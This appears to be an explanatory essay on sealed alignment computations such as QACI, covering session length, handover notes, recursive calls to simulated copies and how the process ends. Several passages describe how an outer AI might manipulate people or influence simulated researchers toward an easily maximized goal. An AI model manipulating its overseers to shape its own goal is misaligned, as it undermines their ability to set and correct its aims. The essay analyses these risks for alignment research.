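# How simulated researchers in a sealed alignment computation stop, hand over work and agree on an output

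## What a sealed alignment computation is and why it needs rules

A sealed alignment computation is a proposed way of giving a very capable AI its goal. A designer writes down, in full mathematical detail, a program in which simulated people study what the AI should aim at, for centuries if they like. The AI's goal is to act on whatever they conclude. Usually nothing from outside enters the program once the designer has fixed it. The simulated researchers may be one person, many copies of one person or a team. Each has to be a model of a real person, accurate enough to determine what that person would write in any situation the program contains.

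A sealed alignment computation belongs to a wider family of proposals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity*, a designer using this approach specifies an AI's values by pointing to something else that determines them, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. An early example is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better and had matured further together. That proposal is described in English, whereas a sealed computation has to be exact enough that somebody with an impossibly fast computer could run it and read off the result.

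The motive for a sealed alignment computation is shortage of time. There is no agreed theory of what goals a powerful AI should have and no reliable way to give it those goals, and people who worry about this think powerful AI may arrive before either exists. The designer can therefore define a computation in which a fictional research team works on the unfinished philosophy and engineering. Specifying a thousand years of the team's work takes no more lines than specifying a week, so the designer can give the team all the time it needs.

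Early critics of this approach thought it odd to solve a problem by imagining a large group of simulated people solving it, and suggested that researchers might as well do the work themselves. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes the sharper objection that philosophers disagree about the method of ethics at least as much as about its content, so giving the AI a method only postpones the difficulty. Both objections count against the idea that delegation makes the philosophy easier, but not against the more modest claim that people would do better with centuries to spare than in a hurry. That claim, however, assumes that people would still be fit to judge after centuries inside a simulation, and many of the problems with these designs come from that assumption.

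### An AI that acts on a result it may never compute

Every design of this kind has an outer AI, which people build in the real world, and a sealed computation, a program whose result sets the outer AI's goal. Orthogonal, a research organisation that took up one of the designs, similarly divides its work into writing a formal goal that would lead to good worlds if an AI pursued it, and designing an AI that accepts a formal goal and returns actions that pursue it.

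The outer AI can act on the sealed computation without running it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to reasoning about n, the number of primes below 2^(2^100). No computer will ever count these primes, but a mathematician can still estimate n, because the prime number theorem implies that about one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers below that limit is prime. An AI could reason about the simulated researchers' conclusions in the same way. For example, it could guess that they will not ask for people to be tortured, without simulating a thousand years of their work.

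People disagree about how far such guessing can go. Suppose the definition contained, instead of the data about a person's brain, only a cryptographic hash of that data (a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original) and an instruction to recover the data by trying every possibility. The result would be mathematically the same, and the designers could still tell that it will not favour torture because they know whose brain it is, but an AI that has only the formula could not. So it is unsafe to assume that the AI can follow any reasoning its designers can follow. Paul Christiano, whose proposal prompted the objection, replied that the AI can also look at the world, notice that humans predict one another rather well, and borrow their models or ask them. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it relies on the AI's knowledge of actual people rather than on the formula,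 and an AI that starts with weak hardware may not have much of that knowledge.

### From a modelled brain to a goal-program

The first detailed design is *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, April 2012). Christiano believed it gave the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

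The definition has two ingredients, H and T. H is a mathematical description of one particular human brain. Nobody could write this description by hand, so the definition specifies it indirectly, as the simplest model that fits the person's observed behavior. T is an idealized computer with unlimited speed and memory, which H operates through a terminal. T could be a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) or a version of Python with unlimited memory. At the end, the computation returns a single number, which the outer AI tries to make as high as possible.

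In the 2012 version, the simulated person scores the AI's behavior inside the computation and outputs a single number. Many summaries, including *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, instead describe the output as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. To choose the number, the person uses a computer that can simulate anything, including worlds like Earth and the outer AI itself. The person can therefore work out what the AI does, judge it, and return a high number if it has behaved well. This gives the people inside fine control over what they reward. For instance, they could reward the AI for replacing itself with a better-designed successor.

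Christiano expected that anybody with such a computer would, early on, make a pleasant place to work and create colleagues, who could be copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from a simulated Earth. Critics thought this asked too much of one person, who would have to organise a productive society from nothing and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. They also thought that small early choices might greatly change how the process unfolded, and that somebody with total control of their surroundings might start by simulating attractive companions and never return to the question. Christiano later gave two reasons for trying a different formulation. A real AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and people in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions, or at least conclusions different from ours.

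In 2022 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake described a related design, the insulated goal-program. The AI's ultimate goal is to run this program unaltered, whereas the goal of Christiano's AI depended only on the program's result. Leake accepted that the AI would probably turn everything that exists into computing hardware, and that humanity, or at least its values, would have to survive inside the program. The program could contain a group of simulated researchers with as much time as they needed to work out alignment. Making the program fully deterministic would insulate it from the AI, though Leake would ideally have allowed one input, the state of the world before the AI began to change it.

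### QACI, or asking a person in the past

Leake's next proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), went back to an AI that acts on a result. It replaces the brain model with a reference to something that really happened:

1. A person who knows the whole plan sits down at a computer. A program generates a large random file, a gigabyte in one version, and sends it to the person. This file is the question.
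2. The person spends a fixed period with it, a day in the first version, and sends back a file of their own. This is the answer.
3. Only then does the AI start.
4. The AI's goal refers to the answer that the same person would have sent if the question had been a different text.

Write QACI(q) for the file that would have stood in the answer's place if the text q had stood in the question's place. In the simplest version the AI maximizes the expected value of U, where

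U = the utility function described by QACI("what should the utility function be?").

The gigabyte of random data serves as an address, though it contains no information about human values. If every bit of the file is random, an independently generated file of the same size has a 1 in 2^8,000,000,000 chance of matching it. The file therefore identifies one stretch of history and the person in it, without the designers having to define "person" or "room" in mathematics. Once the AI has found the place, it can learn about the person by any means it has. A day is short for solving alignment, so the answer may contain a further question for a fresh copy, meaning the same person at the start of the same day with no memory of earlier sessions.

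No ordinary scientific theory specifies what else changes when one file in the past is replaced by another, so the designers have to supply a rule that defines "would have sent". A bad rule might locate the file somewhere they never intended or insert the new text in the wrong way, and the AI would then try to predict the wrong thing. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, built the mathematics from the ground up and believed that most of the critical details were in place. Checking that the rule picks out the right counterfactual is harder than checking that someone has written it down.

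### What the seal buys and what it costs

An AI that has to satisfy living people and keeps asking them what they want has a reason to choose its questions and evidence, or to manipulate the people themselves, so that they give answers that are easy to satisfy. In a sealed design, the researchers never hear from the AI. In QACI, for example, the real person sent the real answer before the AI existed, so the AI could not have influenced it. The same protection lets designers use imperfect parts. In the insulated goal-program, rough neural networks might judge simulated worlds tolerably well as long as no superintelligence is searching for inputs that fool them.

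The seal blocks messages, but the researchers inside can still think about the outer AI, so the seal depends partly on their discipline. If they predict what the AI will do and let the prediction shape their conclusions, the AI's behaviour can influence its own goal, and it might steer them toward a goal that is easy to maximize. One suggested remedy is to give the program no input and have the researchers treat a simulation of the outer AI like any other unsafe AI, running one only once they know how to do so safely. In Christiano's version, they must eventually take the AI into account, because otherwise the number they output would not depend on what the AI does.

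The drawback of sealing the computation is that nobody outside can correct a mistake. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger to show that mistakes can begin as early as the design of the simulated person. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to underlie the empathy on which ethical beliefs rest, so there is also a reason to keep it. Either choice is an ethical decision as well as a modelling one, and nobody can reverse it once the AI is pursuing the result.

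The essay also objects that the designers have replaced the question of what is right and wrong, which people have discussed for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which nobody has strong intuitions. This seems right, though the essay grants that the simulated person's moral views may settle down in the long run, in which case the exact length would hardly matter. But whether they settle may well depend on the other choices about the set-up, so a designer cannot count on it.

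### Where the proposals stand in 2026

Nobody has built a sealed alignment computation, and no emulation of a human brain exists to put inside one. In 2023, Leake's *Orthogonal* announced a European non-profit of the same name, with QACI as its main agenda, and expected significant progress within months to years. The outer AI did not exist either. Orthogonal held that existing AI systems were not strong agents pursuing a coherent goal, and that designers would have to build something new whose goal they could choose. It said the plan would save no more than half of possible futures, and perhaps no more than a tenth.

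*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post from 2025, is the most similar recent proposal. It also relies on a simulated person, but it doesn't seal the simulation off from the world. Since nobody can scan a brain in enough detail, it proposes training a learning system from scratch to imitate one particular human. Trainers would at first give the system recordings from the person's brain that make their next action easy to predict. They would then make the recordings more and more out of date, so that the system has to model the person instead of reading off a decision already taken. The finished emulation would run faster than the person and act in the real world on their behalf.

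Some of the post's concerns also apply to the sealed designs. Predicting a person can be harder than being one, so a system trained to predict a person might become a cleverer mind that imitates them and then behaves differently in unfamiliar situations. The post argues that predicting a fully deterministic agent is no harder than simulating it, and that good brain recordings bring the problem closer to that case. It also concedes that an emulation made once would tend to drift away from its original and would have to keep studying the original to stay aligned, but researchers in a sealed computation have no original to study.

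### Five decisions

Drift, boredom and irreversible mistakes are all reasons for a designer to settle in advance how the work inside proceeds. Any design has to answer five questions:

- How long does one session last? It must be long enough for serious thought and short enough that the person at the end still resembles the person at the start.
- What passes from one session to the next? A fresh copy remembers nothing, so whatever the last one learned has to survive in a handover note.
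- May a researcher put a question to another copy, and what happens to the answer if that copy asks a further question in turn?
- When does the process end, and how does the computation tell a final answer from a draft?
- Who has to approve the output, and who can block it? Simulated people might decide, for example, that the AI should serve them and not the biological humans outside, and a researcher with sole control could write that into the result unopposed.

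If a designer doesn't set rules for stopping, handing over work and agreeing on an output, the design still determines how these happen by default. In Christiano's version, one person works in a single open-ended session, so no handover is needed. The process ends when that person returns a number, and nobody else has to agree to it unless the person has set up colleagues with that power. QACI sends the person back to the same morning after every session, which limits how far any one copy can drift, but the designer has to write most of the other rules explicitly.

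## Fixed-length sessions and the notes that link them

QACI turns one long research project into a chain of short ones. Every session starts from the same saved state, which is the person as they were when the random file arrived on their computer. In the simplest chain, the work proceeds like this:

1. A fresh copy opens the file that stands where the random data stood. In the first session it contains only the designers' question, such as what the AI's utility function should be.
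2. The copy works for the length of the session. Leake's first version allows a day, but a designer could choose a week or more.
3. The copy writes a handover note and sends it as the answer, and the session ends.
4. The computation passes the note, unaltered, to another fresh copy as its question.

The loop repeats until a copy begins its file with an agreed phrase. In more elaborate versions, an answer can also call further copies, so the chain branches.

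A copy can tell almost at once that its session is simulated, because the real person received a gigabyte of noise and the copy has received something readable. The person knew the plan beforehand, so this is not a surprise, though it may be harder to live through than to accept in theory. The thousandth copy starts with the same knowledge, mood and energy as the first, so it can learn what earlier sessions found only from the note.

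### One long life or many short ones

In Christiano's 2012 design, one mind with an unlimited computer works for as long as it likes, rather than in a loop of sessions. Critics asked what such a life would do to a person. One compared it to kidnapping somebody, shutting them in a box and telling them to spend the rest of their life on an obvious moral question. The prisoner might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. The same critic saw problems with the easy fixes. Nobody can cut out only the parts of a brain that produce boredom or resentment. Entertainment might distract the prisoner or change their values. If the simulation ended as soon as the prisoner answered, they might think mostly about their approaching death.

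Christiano replied that the comparison left out the computer, which could supply comfort and company. But he added that their values might change in another way, because somebody who finds an apparently infinite computer in front of them will soon realise that their situation is hypothetical, and may then revise their views on whether hypothetical people matter morally.

One critic added that designing a world from nothing might change someone's character as much as an untested psychedelic drug, but allowed that the result might still be good enough. Christiano's reply works well against the worries about loneliness and discomfort. It works much less well against the worries about procrastination and bad early choices, because the computer that makes the place pleasant also makes both easier.

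Short sessions avoid most of this. No copy lives long enough to go mad from boredom, and a copy who spends the session on entertainment loses only one day of work. Every copy still has to face the fear of ending. Leake was personally willing to accept these "local deaths" for a better chance of saving the world, and noted that the AI could recreate the copies later because the whole process is deterministic. This answer works only if the person chosen feels the same way. Each copy also discovers that they are hypothetical, but the effects of that discovery can build up across sessions only through the notes.

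### How much a copy can read

One critic of QACI described it as a serial processor with a sharp information bottleneck between steps. Another doubted that somebody who keeps losing their memory could solve alignment with a gigabyte of scratch paper. The reply was that a gigabyte holds about a billion letters, and more with compression. This is right about storage, but reading is a much tighter limit:

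- One gigabyte at about five bytes a word is 200 million words.
- A person who reads 250 words a minute for a 40-hour week gets through 600,000 words.
- That is 0.3 percent of the file.

Reading the whole file would take 333 weeks at 40 hours a week, or more than six years without a holiday. A copy whose session lasts a single eight-hour day could read 0.06 percent of it. Typing without a pause at 40 words a minute, a copy produces 96,000 words in a week, so the copies would need more than 2,000 week-long sessions to fill the file by hand. The file therefore has room for almost everything the copies write, but it soon holds more than any one copy has time to read.

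If each session adds only 3,000 words that every later copy must read, reading takes half the week after 100 sessions and the whole week after 200. Research would then stop less than four years into a project that was supposed to have centuries. The copies therefore have to condense the notes as they go, not just add to them.

Longer sessions leave more time for new work. If a copy needs 30 hours to catch up, it has 10 hours left in a 40-hour week, but 130 in a session of four such weeks. Leake listed longer intervals as a possible extension. But a longer session gives the person more time to tire or change, and the designers also have to live through it once, because every session in QACI is a variation on a period that a real person spent.

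### Notes that are programs

To ease the bottleneck, Leake proposes making the note software. The file can begin with a line that makes the computer run the rest as a script, and the script can build a large program that every session uses and improves. A fresh copy might then start the day with a search engine for all earlier results, a course that teaches the new concepts in a sensible order, and tests that rerun old calculations. A copy that reads only 0.3 percent of the file can still make progress if it reads the right part, as scientists do after reading a far smaller share of the world's libraries.

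The copy has to trust the earlier sessions that wrote this software. Anyone reading a prose note can judge each claim in it, but a copy using a search engine cannot see what the search results omit. If an earlier session wrongly filed a good argument under refuted ideas, later sessions may never find it. A copy could audit randomly chosen parts of the program each week, which would catch a common fault fairly quickly but could miss one bad line for a very long time. The problem is smaller for mathematics, because a short proof-checking program can verify a long proof and a copy has time to read the checker, but there is no equivalent for a summary of an ethical debate.

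Leake also suggested giving the sessions a "supercalculator" that would run programs needing a huge amount of computation and return the results. Without it, the inherited software can do only what one ordinary computer can finish before the session ends.

### Ten minutes at a time

Between September and November 2018, the research organisation Ought tested a similar loop with real people. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes how 103 volunteer programmers took turns at 40 problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles solved by writing code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared notes document and a code editor before the next player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over both. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The volunteers solved four of the problems in a total of 48 hours of work.

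That averages 72 minutes per problem, long enough for many players to solve one alone, so the relay looks very inefficient. But the players spread their time unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work, and they think players might improve with practice.

The failures are more useful than the success rate. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem and made substantial progress, but one line of code mishandled the first digit of a number. The mistake was hard to find in ten minutes, so it was still there when the work reached the last player. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which counted as wrong.

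One player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the full ten minutes to read it. This player did best when somebody had left a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players began to mark which parts of their notes others could skip, and some spent whole turns tidying. In at least one document, they proposed that certain players should only organise the notes.

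A 40-hour week is 240 times as long as a relay turn, so a simulated researcher could read a ten-page note and still have most of the week to look for the bug. But the relay problems were small enough that a ten-minute turn was between a ninth and a half of the time each one needed, whereas a week is about one part in 52,000 of a thousand-year project. The length of the session therefore matters less than whether the researchers can divide the work into pieces that fit inside it. People often manage this with code, but it is much less clear that they can do it with an argument about what is valuable, where changing one premise may alter everything else.

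QACI has an advantage over the relay because the reader and the writer are the same person, so they share habits, shorthand and a sense of what is obvious. However, the writer may have spent the week with ideas that are new to the reader, and can easily forget to explain something learned only a few days earlier.

Researchers can also explain too much in a handover note. The discussion of the relay describes an experiment in which people passed on strategies for using a tool, with strict limits on what each person could tell the next. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early. A note that records which approaches failed may therefore be safer than one that also gives a confident explanation of why they failed.

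### What happens to a text in a chain

Psychologists have studied chains like these since 1932, when Frederic Bartlett had people retell a story from memory, each working from the previous person's version. Unfamiliar details dropped out, and the story came to resemble the kinds of story the tellers already knew. Later researchers use the word "attractor" for a form that retellings approach from many starting points.

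QACI passes files on exactly, so the notes can drift only when a copy rewrites them. But each copy can read only a limited amount, which forces the copies to condense the notes. After enough rounds of condensing, the part that copies actually read may keep little of the original wording.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of this kind on six language models. They began with 20 human-written texts. At each step, a new instance of the model received only the previous text and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Each chain had 50 steps, and the researchers ran five chains for every combination of text, model and instruction.

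They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, running chain after chain moves every text toward the same value, I / (1 − s). The strength of the attraction is 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, texts that start at 0 and 1 reach 0.4 and 0.6 after one chain, 0.48 and 0.52 after two, and converge to 0.5.

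Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of property, model and instruction. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero. On average, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter, while GPT-4o mini made them longer. The attractors were strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Results after a single step were a poor guide to results after a whole chain. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's texts looked less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

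Tighter instructions also helped in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which studied repeated translation through other languages. Distortion built up along the chain, and how much depended on the languages. Making the model's output less random and telling the model to stay close to the text reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

The speed of drift in these experiments is weak evidence about QACI. The models lacked a goal that lasted from step to step, time to check their work and access to the original text, all of which a simulated researcher could have. The direction of drift is more worrying. In the main experiments the same model worked at every step, so the same tendencies acted on the text 50 times, and QACI also puts the same person at every step. Research on an unsolved problem is also much more like continuing a text than rephrasing one, and the pull was strongest when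 the models continued a text.

If many chains of copies began from different ideas and all reached the same moral view, that would be weak evidence for the view, because the agreement could come from good arguments or from this particular person's tendency to lean that way. Leake granted that strange ideas could spread through the copies and take over, and said only that it seemed unlikely. The chain experiments don't settle how likely it is, but they show that a chain can end up far from where it started without any single step looking odd.

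### Language-model agents that restart with notes

Software engineers now routinely face the problem of fresh copies. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor, can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Long projects therefore run over several sessions, and VentureBeat quoted the AI company Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic's solution was to have one agent set up the project and later agents do a little at a time, each leaving files for the next.

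KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much such notes are worth. They took 75 tasks from a standard set of real software problems, interrupted an agent at fixed points and froze its files. A second agent then took over with one of four things: the files alone, the files and a full log of the first agent's work, the files and a free-form summary, or the files and a structured note with set headings. This gave 181 handovers and 2,172 runs across three successor models. The closest match to QACI is the case where a model called Qwen took over from another instance of itself:

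| What the successor received | Tasks solved | Median number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and full log | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and structured note | 50.8% | 55 |

Notes roughly halved the work but hardly changed how many tasks the agent solved. The gain in solved tasks was statistically significant for only one of the three successor models, the one that did worst with the files alone. The full log did best on most measures, but its starting prompt was almost nine times as long as the one with a structured note, and over thousands of sessions such logs would soon become unreadable. Successors that had only the files needed the most steps when the first agent had already run a test, failed it and tried a repair, because the files do not show what failed or why the code changed. Failed attempts are therefore among the most useful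 things to put in a note, though people are often tempted to leave them out.

Engineers have also compared restarts with one continuous session. In March 2026, Anthropic described an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that tended to wrap up its work too soon as it approached what it took to be its limit. Restarting with a structured note fixed this, but summarising the old conversation and continuing did not. The tendency had largely gone in the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineers dropped the restarts and ran one long session. The better arrangement thus depends on the weaknesses of the mind doing the work. The designer of a sealed computation has to choose an arrangement once, because the simulated person will not improve as the engineers' models did.

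*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gives the strongest warning about notes. The study tested 19 models on documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounts, recipes and music notation. A model made a complicated edit, and then a separate session with no memory of the first had to undo it, so a perfect editor would return the original document every time. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or damaged about 25 percent of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was 50 percent.

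About 80 percent of this damage came from occasional large failures, in which a model went through several rounds almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. The weaker models mostly deleted material. The best models more often left it in place but made it wrong, which is harder for the next reader to notice. Longer documents fared worse. GPT-5.4 kept 91 percent of a document of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) but only 60 percent of one ten times as long. Splitting, merging and sorting material were among the hardest edits. A tidying session performs these same operations, so the sessions that keep a long note readable may also be the most likely to damage it.

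These figures describe models from early 2026, and progress has been fast. The final score rose from 15 percent for GPT-4o to 72 percent for GPT-5.4, which Laban and colleagues date 16 months later. A careful person with a week would probably do better than any of the models tested, and could keep an untouched backup in the same file. Results also varied greatly with the material. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with no meaningful loss.

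The best example of a long chain that worked also comes from coding. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running 16 agents in parallel for two weeks in early 2026, over nearly 2,000 sessions that each began with an empty memory. The agents kept instructions and progress files up to date for their successors, and when they were stuck they often kept a list of failed approaches too. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

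Carlini spent most of the effort on tests and feedback, so that each new agent could orient itself without help. Late in the project, new features began to break old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting changes that did this. When all the agents got stuck on the same bugs while compiling Linux, Carlini compiled most of it with an established compiler and the rest with the agents' compiler, which showed where the faults were. Simulated researchers could use similar tests for their software and proofs. They have no trusted reference for checking a conclusion about what people ought to value, and the only check inside the chain is the judgement of another copy of the same person.

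## Passing the question on to another copy

In the simplest QACI chain, the designers write a loop that sends every handover note to one more copy of the same person. Leake's fuller design instead lets the person decide whether to pass the question to another copy. The person's answer can be any mathematical expression whose value is a utility function, and the expression can contain QACI itself, the function that takes a question and gives the answer the person would have sent. An answer that contains QACI makes a recursive call, because its value depends on what another copy would answer.

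Leake's example is a user called Cindy. The first simulated Cindy opens a file containing only "what should the utility function be?" and enough spaces to fill a gigabyte. She cannot solve that in one session, so she writes down her early ideas and returns an expression of this form:

QACI("This is only the first round, but here are my first guesses: …")

The value of her answer is whatever a second Cindy would return after reading those guesses. The second Cindy makes a little progress and returns another call containing more ideas. If the fourth Cindy writes out a utility function V, then the third answer also equals V, because it was defined as the fourth answer. The second and first answers equal V for the same reason. The first Cindy never finds out what V is, because her session ended when she sent her file.

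Nobody fixes the number of sessions in advance. According to Leake, each copy decides whether to start one more session, several, or a different process of reflection. A copy who thinks that a series of days, each forgotten afterward, is a bad way to do philosophy could instead return the definition of a simulated research institute, if she can write one.

### What a call returns

Cindy sends a string of bits, and the definition needs a rule for reading it as mathematics. Leake and Persson assume a function for this, written here as Eval, which takes a text and a required type. Eval returns the text's value if the text is a valid expression in an agreed formal language and the value has the required type. Otherwise it returns nothing. For example, when the required type is a whole number, "1+2" gives 3 and "hello" gives nothing.

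A call also returns a weighted set of possible answers, because the definition has to find Cindy's answer inside a mathematical description of an entire world, and there are many ways to look for it. The weights in QACI(q) are between 0 and 1 and add up to at most 1. A text gets more weight if simple, fast programs can find it soon after the question in worlds where q has replaced the original file. The designers hope that the text with the most weight is the one Cindy would have written.

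The evaluator takes the heaviest text that parses as mathematics of the required type. With made-up weights, a call for a utility function might return this:

| Text | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.40 | None |
| An expression for V₁ | 0.30 | V₁ |
| An expression for V₂ | 0.10 | V₂ |

The evaluator skips the random characters and takes V₁. This protects the computation against a garbled file but not a bad one, because a hostile text with a weight of 0.35 would be chosen as long as it parsed.

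For the outermost call, whose value goes to the outer AI, Leake and Persson keep every text that parses and rescale the weights to add up to 1. In the example, V₁ would count for 75 percent and V₂ for 25 percent. Leake and Persson leave open whether the AI should then average the two functions or use a bargaining rule that makes it harder for one function to threaten another.

Each recursive call has to know where in the world the original question file was, so that it can put a new text there. If every call searched for the location again, an error would become more likely as the chain grew. With a success rate of 99.9 percent per search, a chain of 1,000 calls would find the right place every time in only 37 percent of cases. Leake therefore has Cindy return a function instead of a finished expression. The evaluator gives this function the location it has already found, and any call inside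 the function reuses it.

The search for the answer still starts over with every call. Leake and Persson add a signature to each answer, computed from both the answer and the question, so a search for the answer to one question should not pick up the answer to another. This matters in a long chain, where thousands of questions may look very similar.

### Chains and graphs

A call can appear inside a question as well as inside an answer, and this lets copies work side by side. Suppose a copy wants to compare two views of what is valuable. She can return an expression with three parts:

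a = Eval_text(QACI("Work out what follows if only happiness matters."))

b = Eval_text(QACI("Work out what follows if only people's preferences matter."))

result = Eval_utility(QACI("Read these two reports and return a utility function: " + a + b))

Two copies write the reports without seeing each other's work, and a third copy reads both. Including the copy who wrote the expression, this takes four sessions. The call graph has a one-way link from each report to the third copy's question, because the text of that question does not exist until both reports do. Leake imagined copies building enormous graphs like this, partly to protect against sessions that fail.

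A copy in QACI cannot stop in the middle of a thought, consult somebody and carry on. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* discusses the same difficulty for real workers who have 15 minutes each, and lists three ways round it:

- Stop the worker's clock while the replies come in. This gives the worker extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of a short session.
- Let a different worker take over after each reply, using notes.
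- Have the worker write a small program that combines the replies.

Ought preferred the second. QACI uses the third, but a copy can get much the same effect as the second by writing a program that sends the replies to a fresh copy, as in the example.

### Facts that no computer can find

The expression inside a question can be anything that the formal language can define. One of Leake's examples is Halts(P, x), which is true if the program P eventually stops when it runs on the input x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out correctly for every P and x. But each case still has a definite answer, so a copy can return

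QACI("The answer is: " + Halts(P, x))

and the next copy will open a file with the correct answer in it. For example, P might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. A single word in the file would then settle Goldbach's conjecture. In effect, the copies have an oracle, a source of mathematical answers that no real machine could supply.

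The outer AI has no such oracle and has to guess what the file would contain. If it gives P a 30 percent chance of stopping, it has to predict one Cindy who reads "true" and another who reads "false", and weight their conclusions accordingly. A copy who asks for 20 unrelated facts of this kind creates up to 1,048,576 possible files. Using the oracle can therefore make the researchers better informed but leave the AI less certain of what they will decide.

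*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes the whole definition as highly uncomputable. It suggests that the AI approximate the result with something like logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Its reason for optimism is that even a human can make some helpful guesses about what such a process would favour. This argument is much less convincing for any conclusion that depends on what the oracle would reply.

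### Calls that have no value

If copies can call copies without limit, some calls never return an answer. Suppose a copy reads a question q, finds it too hard and returns QACI(q), which passes the same question to a fresh copy. The fresh copy is the same person with the same file, so she does the same, and no copy ever works on the question.

It helps to treat the answer as an unknown, x, and write down what each reply says about it:

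| What the copy returns when asked q | Equation | Consistent values |
|---|---|---|
| The number 7 | x = 7 | 7 |
| Whatever a copy would answer to q | x = x | Every value |
| Half of what a copy would answer to q, plus 1 | x = x/2 + 1 | 2 |
| The opposite of what a copy would answer to q, yes or no | x = not x | None |

A computer that worked through the calls one at a time would finish only in the first case. The third case has a single consistent value, but the computer would keep calling copies and never reach it.

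The second case allows too many consistent answers. The same problem arises in HCH, an older scheme of Christiano's in which a person can consult copies of themselves. A reader of Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out that some of the consistent answers might be very strange, and that one might be a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever receives it into returning the same text. Christiano agreed that the definition fits a whole class of solutions unless every line of questions eventually ends, and that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out.

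Changing the note each time only delays the loop. A question in QACI has a fixed length, so the number of possible questions is finite and an endless chain must eventually repeat one. If the person is deterministic, everything after that repeats too. There are so many possible gigabyte files that a repeat would take longer to occur than any research project could need, but that delay doesn't ensure that anyone stops.

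The last row of the table causes trouble of a different kind. A copy who has read q, and who knows how the scheme works, can write 1 − QACI(q), where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Whatever value this has, it should have the other one. (If fractions are allowed, 1/2 is consistent, but then the copy can simply ask for a yes or no.)

One critic of QACI used this example to argue that the evaluator Leake and Persson assume cannot exist. The argument relies on a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which implies that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. The critic concluded that Cindy must write her answers in a weaker language than the one the designers use to define Eval, so no expression in her language can mean exactly what QACI means.

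A rule that contradictory expressions count as nothing, like "hello", would not prevent contradictions, because Cindy could then write an expression that equals 1 if it counts as nothing and counts as nothing otherwise.

The critic thought the most elegant repair was to have many versions of QACI, one for each ordinal. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity. An answer at level 0 may contain no calls, and an answer at any higher level may call only lower levels. Any descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every chain of calls ends. This works even from the first infinite level, where a copy may call any finite level, such as a million, but after that the levels can only go down. The designers would not have to choose the length of the project, so most of the freedom Leake wanted would remain. However, they would have to give up the simple definition, in which one function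 calls itself.

### A budget that shrinks

The finite version of this repair limits the process with a budget. In Ought's notation, f(x, n) is the answer to task x when the whole process may use at most n calls to a human worker. Whoever asks a further question decides how much of their own budget to give it.

Take a budget of 7 and let every session cost 1, including the first:

- The first copy receives 7 and spends 1 on her own session. She splits the remaining 6 between two questions, giving 3 to each.
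- Each of the two copies who receive 3 spends 1 and passes on two questions with a budget of 1 each.
- Each of the four copies at the bottom has just enough for her own session. She cannot call anyone, so she has to answer.

This comes to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 sessions. The first copy could instead have passed all 6 remaining sessions to one successor, who passed 5 to the next, and so on, for a chain of seven. She could also have given 5 to a hard question and 1 to an easy one.

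A budget of 7 allows at most 7 sessions, however the copies split it, and in general a budget of n allows at most n. A copy with a budget of 1 makes no calls, so she uses one session. Now suppose the rule holds for every budget smaller than n. A copy with a budget of n uses 1 for her own session and hands out shares that add up to at most n − 1. By assumption, each share leads to at most as many sessions as its size, so the total is at most n.

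In Ought's scheme, any unused budget goes back to the person who asked, who can use it on another question. A QACI copy has already finished by the time any budget comes back, so the program she leaves behind would have to handle it.

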